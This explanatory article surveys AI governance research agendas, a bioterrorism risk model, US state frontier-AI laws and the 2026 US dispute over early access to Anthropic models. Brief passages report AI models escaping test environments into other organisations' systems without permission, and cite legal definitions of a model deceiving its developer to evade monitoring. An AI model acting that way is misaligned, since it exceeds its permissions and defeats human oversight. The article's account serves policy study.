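# Research agendas in AI governance and policy, and how their priorities differ

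## What an AI governance research agenda is and where today's agendas came from

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It covers national laws such as the European Union's AI Act, companies' internal rules for deciding whether a new system is ready for release, technical standards, treaties between states, and technical checks on what a system can do or whether its developer has kept a promise. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) distinguishes research on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI from the neighbouring field of AI safety, which deals with the engineering.

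A few terms recur in nearly all writing on the subject. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems among the most capable that exist. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and also the number of operations those chips perform. Researchers measure the size of a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Dafoe listed compute among the main inputs to AI progress, along with talent, data, insight and money, and cited an estimate that the compute used in leading training runs had doubled every three and a half months over five years. Chips are much easier to count than insight, which helps explain why so many later proposals focus on them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters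 anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall the copies, so rules that rely on supervising the developer have little effect on the model after its release.

### What a research agenda does

A research agenda is a published statement of the questions a group thinks most need study. It usually includes the reasons for studying them and the intended users of the research. The group has not yet committed to answers, but its choice of questions reveals a good deal about what it expects to go wrong.

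An agenda helps researchers enter a field faster. In 2018, Dafoe warned newcomers that getting up to speed could take several months, and offered his agenda to help them. He deliberately did not rank his questions, and asked researchers to choose those that seemed important, tractable and neglected, and for which they had some advantage over others.

Funders use agendas to specify what they will fund. The foundation Schmidt Sciences published the 2026 agenda of its AI at Work programme as a call for proposals, *Advancing quantitative social science research*, which offers early-career economists and other social scientists up to $200,000 to study worker displacement and scientific productivity. The AI developer Anthropic attached *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) to a fund of $200 million. Governments also use agendas to try to influence what others fund. Singapore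 AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the result of an international meeting that May, sets out shared priorities to attract public and private investment to safety research.

Officials have different needs. GovAI, a research organisation that began as Dafoe's centre at Oxford and now has its main office in London, describes them in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Decision-makers often lack basic facts, such as how much AI currently raises productivity, how American and Chinese AI companies compare, or whether AI makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. They also often lack a full picture of their options and the trade-offs among them, and government bodies in particular have too few expert staff. A research agenda can help fill the first two gaps if it focuses on questions whose answers would change a decision. Filling the third requires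 training people, which is why organisations such as GovAI run fellowships alongside their research.

### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe first drafted his text in July 2017 and released the full version in August 2018. The field's later agendas usually start from it. It came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Dafoe, government and company leaders were asking for advice on AI policy at the time, while scholars paid the subject almost no attention.

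Dafoe's motivating example was an AI company that comes to believe, within a year, that a big push of 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations, military strategy or AI research itself. Governance researchers were to work out beforehand what the company, its rivals and governments should do. He named four routes to catastrophe: totalitarian rule that AI surveillance and persuasion make hard to dislodge; war between great powers; superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values; and a slow erosion of values, as each competitor gives up what it cares about to keep up.

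He divided the work into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Research on the *technical landscape* is like studying steel and its price, because it establishes what is possible and what it costs. Research on *AI politics* is like studying developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can harm one another in pursuing them. Research on *ideal governance* is like drawing a master plan that all of them might accept.

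One question from the technical cluster is how much extra money, time and compute it takes to make an advanced system safe. Dafoe grouped existing views by their answer. On the easy view, reliable safety adds perhaps 1 to 10% to the cost of development; on the middle view, 10 to 100%; and on the hard view, more than 100%. Existing institutions can probably manage if safety adds little to the cost and a small lead over rivals is worth little. But if both are large, every developer has a strong reason to skimp on safety, and governance may need far more drastic measures.

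The politics cluster takes up that second case. One of its questions is whether a race to build advanced AI grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A developer that could pause for tests with a long lead may feel unable to when a rival is close behind. Dafoe thought this hypothesis plausible and important, but he posed it as a question to test with models and historical cases, and he pointed to an economic model in which racing is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

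A representative question in ideal governance is which arrangement could prevent dangerous AI development with the least intrusion on freedom. Dafoe allowed that safety might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down. He also saw that an institution with such powers could become a tyranny, which was the first of his four catastrophes. He called ideal governance the least developed of the three clusters, both in his own text and among people working on the subject.

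Dafoe explained that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes. Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean that such dangers were probable, or that the most important risks were the extreme ones. His agenda therefore shows what research follows from putting extreme risks first, but offers much less help in deciding whether to do so.

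### How the field branched

The best overview of what came next is *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It covers work up to about the time of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and defines the field as both studying and shaping the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI. The inclusion of shaping matters because many of the people who write these agendas also advise the bodies they study.

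Maas divides the field by how far the work has moved from a problem towards a policy, whereas Dafoe divided it by subject. Problem-clarifying research estimates how fast AI will advance, who will build it, how hard it will be to control, and how the public and officials see it, because everything else depends on these facts. It also draws on history, from the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy to the regulation of genetically modified crops. Option-identifying research identifies who could act and what means they could use. Prescriptive research argues for particular measures.

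The middle branch covers many possible points of intervention. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities or give its board the authority to pause a project. An industry can agree on outside audits. Chip makers and their suppliers can track where chips go. Legislatures can require licences or change liability law. Governments can restrict exports or attach conditions to their purchases. Employees can strike, and campaigners can sue. International bodies can set standards, inspect, or host treaty talks. The proposals in the prescriptive branch combine these measures in different ways, and range from licences for frontier developers to a treaty capping the compute anyone may use.

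Maas found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. He estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of that work was unpublished. Maas treats the basic facts about AI's future as the cruxes of the field, meaning that people who estimate them differently will favour different measures even if they share the same values.

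Organisations have since specialised. The institute that published the review (LawAI) now splits its work among three teams, according to its *Research* page. One team covers United States law, including compute, liability and insurance. Another covers European Union law, and the third covers newer legal questions, such as how AI agents fit with the rule of law. An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

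GovAI went the other way and widened. Its research in 2025 fell into six workstreams, which GovAI describes roughly as follows.

| Workstream | Examples from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, meaning its published rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards |
| Threat modelling | Step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could come about, with estimates for each step, including one on bioterrorism |
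| US policy | Better government data on AI and jobs; whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the US |
| Economics of AI | How many of a company's tasks language models could affect; a trial of AI tools in legal work |
| Regulatory design | A forecast of how many models will pass various levels of training compute by 2028; direct supervision of frontier developers |
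| Agent governance | Shared technical systems that link an AI agent's actions to an accountable user |

For 2026 the organisation planned to add four areas: societal resilience, or a society's ability to absorb, contain and recover from harms it did not prevent; the use of AI by states, including their armed forces; AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems; and how AI could increase innovation and economic growth.

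Dafoe had already written about some of these subjects, including state surveillance, military uses and the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. The clearest change is the interest in growth, since Dafoe had set opportunities aside, partly because markets were more likely to address them. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, attributes the broader programme to changes in the technology. When the organisation began, the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games, and the idea that AI would transform the world was speculative. He writes that the question now is what decision-makers can do to shape a transformation already under way. The audience probably matters too, since GovAI is expanding in Washington and its US work follows subjects that American officials have taken up, such as export promotion, the workforce and competitiveness.

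GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double what it spent in 2024, and its research team grew from 11 people to 17. Its named funders are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with many donors who gave through the online platforms Giving What We Can and Every.org.

### What separates one agenda from another

People often divide this work into "near-term" research, on matters such as privacy and biased algorithms, and "long-term" research, on much more advanced AI. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels conflate four separate things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These don't always go together. For example, present-day algorithms could entrench an inequality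 that lasts for generations. Researchers who divide the field in two may never study this kind of long-term harm from near-term technology.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in all strategically important activities) with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was over whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

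They trace such differences partly to motive. Some people want to work on the largest possible harms, even if that requires speculation, while others prefer problems they can already observe and understand. Open Philanthropy belonged to the first group. It wrote in 2016 that, other things equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people, and more deeply. Under its new name, it is now one of GovAI's main funders. Because GovAI and Open Philanthropy shared that outlook from early on, we can't tell from the funding alone whether it shaped GovAI's agenda or was given because the agenda already fit.

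Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions describe the problems that researchers choose, but two groups could agree on all four and still disagree about what to do or whom to advise. It is more useful to compare today's agendas by the harm their authors fear most, the kind of intervention they favour, the pace of AI progress they assume, and who they intend to use their findings.

Dafoe feared war, tyranny and the loss of human control, while Schmidt Sciences' programme is about displaced workers. Both concern AI and society, but almost no finding from one would settle a question in the other. People who share a fear may also choose different policy tools. Someone worried about a catastrophic accident, for example, might turn to liability law, chip controls or a treaty.

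Which questions are worth asking depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Dafoe thought his questions about inequality, job losses and public opinion would generally be less relevant if AI that could reason broadly across domains arrived within ten years. Likewise, studying the order in which abilities arrive would be wasted effort if many suddenly arrived together. One response is to plan for several speeds, as UK government officials did in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the fastest trajectory, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One scenario, Take-Off, combines strong growth with widespread job losses and severe risks from AI systems that do not do what people want.

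Finally, the intended user affects what counts as a useful answer. An employer or a labour ministry wants a reliable estimate of how a tool affects jobs. A company drafting a safety framework wants to know at what level of capability it should stop, and a regulator wants to know how to tell whether the company did. GovAI does work for both companies and regulators. Its researchers comment on companies' frameworks, and one was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

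## Regulating the companies that build frontier AI

The questions that companies and regulators bring to GovAI are part of a wider research agenda on frontier AI developers. Researchers working on this agenda study what developers should have to assess before releasing a model, what they should disclose, and which harms they should have to prevent.

The main argument for regulating developers first is that only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so a rule that binds them affects every model at the frontier. The alternative is to supervise the models' users, who are far more numerous. Developers also have the best information about a model because they can test it before anyone else has it. If the gravest dangers come from abilities that only the most capable models have, a few well-chosen duties for developers could prevent a great deal of harm while leaving almost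 every other business alone.

Workable rules depend on a sequence that begins with a threat model, which describes step by step how a harm could occur. A capability evaluation then tests whether an AI model could help someone take one of those steps. A risk threshold sets how much ability, or how much danger, is too much. When a model reaches the threshold, the company takes protective measures, called safeguards, and outside auditors check that it did. Companies describe most of this in their safety frameworks. An error early in the sequence affects everything after it. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company applied its threshold faithfully even if the threshold was set at the wrong level.

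### A threat model with numbers

Several companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but officials can't tell from a test score how many lives are at stake. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to connect the two. The paper considers one narrow path, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. State weapons programmes and other kinds of attack would need separate risk models.

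Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people of a given type
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities and other obstacles would fail to stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

He applies it to three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He estimates that about 89,000 people could make a suitable virus today and that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year.

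He then supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% (Righetti rounds this to 1.0%), because he assumes the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than the specialists are. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

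Expected deaths are the chance of an epidemic multiplied by the number it would kill, so dividing by the chance recovers the deaths per epidemic:

- without AI help: 2,000 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 1.3 million
- with AI help: 14,000 ÷ 0.0105 ≈ 1.3 million
- the increase alone, using the rounded 1.0%: 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

The increase amounts to roughly one additional epidemic every 120 years. Each would kill well over a million people, but in most years nobody would die from this cause.

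Righetti's own input for deaths per epidemic is higher, at 2.5 million (range 100,000 to 10 million). The figures differ because he ran 100,000 simulations in which all the inputs varied at once, and reported the median result. When a few outcomes are enormous, the median falls below the average. So 12,000 is too low as an estimate of the average over the simulations, even if every assumption in the model is right.

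Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows the medians, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with the AI system | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
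| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with the AI system | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are fairly close to Righetti's, but the experts' median for expected deaths rises by only 2,000, a sixth of his increase. Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and on some inputs one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's. The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning before answering, which may have pulled their figures towards his.

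According to Righetti, the evidence is weakest on how many people would try, and on whether the viruses available to them could cause an epidemic. Expected deaths depend heavily on how many try. If the AI system raises only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If it raises only the share of graduates who try, to one in a million, they stay below 33,000. If it does both, they exceed 100,000. In the main scenario, Righetti assumed that AI help would double the share who try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Laboratory trials can measure skill but can't test that assumption, so research on what motivates attackers could change the estimate as much as another round of trials.

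### From test results to decisions

Capability evaluations also have difficulties. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a growing mismatch between what people can demonstrate about a model's performance and what the model can do in practice. It is hard to tell how much an AI system adds to what a person could have done without it, because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work depends on practical skills that people rarely write down. Righetti's laboratory test would measure that addition directly, but it takes three months, and the developer may have a newer model by then.

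Experts have also underestimated how fast these abilities would arrive. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists and forecasters how advances in language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. GovAI reports that models had already crossed capability thresholds the experts expected only after 2030. A regulator who timed new duties by those forecasts would have been years late. GovAI researchers have since proposed a standard format for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, which would at least let outsiders see how a company reached its results.

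Even a perfect test would not settle how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti concludes that his scenario meets this definition. But his figure of 12,000 deaths is an average across many uneventful years and a rare catastrophe, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worse than a steady toll of the same size. He recommends targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. GovAI researchers surveyed experts on who should set thresholds, and the experts generally agreed that several groups should take part.

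Companies also have to decide what to compare a new model with. Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model without them. Suppose that one company's release has raised the yearly risk in Righetti's model from 0.15% to 1.0%. A second company with an equally capable model can reasonably argue that its own release adds almost no risk, because anyone who wanted such help already has it. But if the second company then drops its safeguards, the first has less reason to restore its own, and the risk stays at 1.0%. GovAI researchers have raised concerns about these clauses. It remains unclear how a regulator could prevent this without penalising the more careful company, whose safeguards achieve less while its rival has none.

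The safeguards Righetti names are filters that block dangerous requests, the removal of hazardous material from training data, and limits on who may use a model. He expects them to reduce the risk substantially, but his headline figures all describe the risk without them. The figures don't include an estimate of how much each safeguard lowers the risk from a determined user.

A model may also lose a safeguard when someone else modifies it. GovAI researchers have studied these downstream developers, who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) or build on it in other ways. The original developer can't foresee every change, while a downstream developer knows what it changed but may lack the staff and money to repeat the original safety tests. Rules that apply only to the original developer would therefore miss risks from changes it didn't foresee, but applying the full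 rules to everyone who adapts a model would burden thousands of small companies whose changes are harmless.

GovAI has also studied outside compliance reviews, which come at the end of the chain. These reviews are easy when the company has promised to run a named test before release. If it has promised "appropriate" safeguards, the reviewer has to decide what "appropriate" means, and needs enough access and technical knowledge to defend that decision.

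### What the law now requires

Three American states have made parts of this chain legal requirements. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

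The laws are similar in scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each covers models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million, who must publish safety frameworks. The laws concern catastrophic risks, which in Illinois means the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Levi and colleagues give New York's figure as 100 people, but it is 50 in the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*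 (2026).

Illinois goes furthest on audits. Most of its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

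The audit's main limitation is the standard it applies. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. Illinois requires a framework to cover subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights (a model's trained parameters), but the developer sets each threshold. A company with a demanding framework could therefore fail an audit that a company with a lax one would pass. Research on how to set good thresholds bears directly on whether these audits will be meaningful.

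Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence. New York and Illinois require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. But Illinois counts the theft of model weights as critical only if it leads to death or injury, so a company may have nothing to report if its stolen weights have not yet hurt anyone. The main exception to this requirement of harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fall outside these definitions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Researchers would want to study cases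 like these, but most would probably not count under the Illinois definition.

Outsiders will see little of what companies do report. New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and the Illinois agency that receives them has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first anonymised summary. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

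New York is still building the office that will receive its reports. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

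The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine providers of these models from August 2026. Signatories commit to describing how they intend their models to behave, according to a paper summary on GovAI's *Luca Righetti* profile page. This gives researchers another task, because these descriptions are useful to a regulator only if someone can test the models against them.

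The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees them all. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

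The companies have since agreed that by 31 December they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Outside auditing is due to begin a year earlier under the accord than in Illinois, but a company that ignores the accord faces no fine, while Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

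### Objections to the agenda

One worry is that safety rules protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers can. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill while industry trade groups opposed it. OpenAI's support fits that worry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the law asks for little that OpenAI was not already doing. The revenue threshold answers much of the worry about newcomers, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue needs no annual audit in Illinois, even if it trains a frontier model. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is a weak barrier to entry and perhaps also a weak deterrent.

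Incompatible rules could still favour companies with large legal departments. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes the three laws as largely harmonised and in effect a national standard. The laws' shared thresholds and definitions support the second reading for now. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would favour companies in a more troubling way. As introduced, it would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, whether or not those documents described good safeguards.

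A different objection is that the science can't yet support the rules. Righetti's ranges span two or three orders of magnitude, and the trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* replies that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build such a system. Many of the experts behind the Federation of American Scientists' findings were also confident that risk can be meaningfully reduced today, despite the uncertainty.

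Weak measurement is a more serious objection to some duties than to others. A legal ban on releasing any model above a fixed capability score would need a reliable score, and none exists for biological risk. Companies can report incidents and protect whistleblowers without such a score, and publishing test methods can help improve the tests. Weak measurement is therefore a reason to begin with disclosure rather than to require nothing.

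The hardest objection to answer is that these rules miss most of the harm people suffer from AI. MultiState notes that all three state laws focus on frontier models and the most severe dangers. They don't cover a fraudster using an ordinary chatbot or an employer using a biased algorithm to reject applicants. Supporters can reply that other laws cover such cases, and according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. This is a good defence of the statutes, which need not do everything, but it is less convincing as a defence of research priorities, because researchers who work on rare catastrophes have less time for harms that are already common. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophes are, and the experts' ranges for expected deaths from the one Righetti modelled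 run from a few hundred a year to half a million.

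## Designing regulators, safety institutes and international bodies

Researchers who study institutions start from gaps like the one in New York, where the office that will receive AI incident reports is still being set up. A rule has effect only if an institution can apply it. That institution needs the expertise to understand a report, information beyond what the company volunteers, enough independence to resist pressure from companies and politicians, and the authority to act, without which nobody has to follow its findings.

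Another argument for studying institutions before rules is that AI changes quickly. A legislature that writes a particular safety test into law has to guess which dangers will matter in a few years, and experts have already been wrong by years about when AI would gain biological capabilities. A competent regulator can change its requirements as it learns.

### Supervision and its alternatives

Licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, is the most direct way to give a regulator authority. GovAI's 2023 proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that licences might be appropriate because the next generation of models may be able to design chemical weapons or evade human control. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects that licensing adapts slowly and protects established companies from new ones. It prefers standards that practitioners develop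 from experience. Licences for release also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

Detailed rules are more predictable than broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* contrasts a principle, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that requires developers to follow a specific evaluation protocol. A company can easily tell whether it has followed the rule, but it may keep following it after the protocol has stopped measuring anything useful. The principle lasts longer, but someone has to decide what it requires in each case.

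In GovAI's work on regulatory supervision, public servants would make that decision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Under his scheme, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more, read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

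Supervision differs most clearly from fixed rules when a company has met every written requirement and its model still looks dangerous. A supervisor can intervene, while an inspector who can only enforce the rules has to let the release go ahead. Supervisors can also choose to do very little if the danger turns out to be small, without waiting for a legislature to repeal anything. And because they watch the whole company, they can learn about models it hasn't released. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise recommends that statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

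Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision makes sense only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, if the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and if supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is too early to know whether every lighter approach fails, since the American state laws that rely mainly on disclosure have barely begun to operate.

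Banking supervision suggests how many staff an AI regulator might need. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising six frontier developers would take 90 to 120 people. Britain's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, according to the personal site veda.ng, so a government can recruit on this scale.

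Banking also shows the dangers of supervision. Supervisors may grow too deferential to a company they deal with every day, especially if it could later hire them at a much higher salary. Wills adds that they may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or attract hackers who want the secrets they hold. He considers these problems manageable, but the Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

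Another option is to leave most of the inspection to private bodies, which can pay market salaries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The weakness is that certifiers would have an incentive to please the developers who pay them. Government would therefore still need its own experts to notice when a certifier's standards fell and withdraw its authorisation.

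### What safety institutes can and cannot do

Many governments have built up that expertise in bodies with little authority. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes an AI safety institute as a state-backed body that evaluates advanced models, researches risk assessment, and helps governments, companies and academics exchange information. Such institutes have no direct regulatory power. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. They are now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union instead gave its AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies, which took effect in August 2026.

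An institute without such powers needs the developer's permission to test a model. Developers have a reason to agree, since expert testers may find a flaw before an attacker does, but developers can also restrict access or disregard the results.

Influence within government can partly make up for missing legal powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June the administration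 stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

### The American dispute over early access

A dispute over Anthropic's most capable models showed how weak CAISI's position was. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump responded with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong to it, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to select. Release to these partners may come well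 before release to the public. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified possible gaps: developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created a useful basis for regulation but should have made participation mandatory. Events soon cast doubt on how voluntary participation was. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

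- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It also gives a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic can't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdraws the models from everyone.
- **26 June:** The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request.
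- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic restores Fable 5 the next day.
- **8 July:** Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.
- **Early August:** The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what justified the withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in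 responding to the government's concerns. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that no one reported an expert-led evaluation, so outsiders have little evidence to check either account against.

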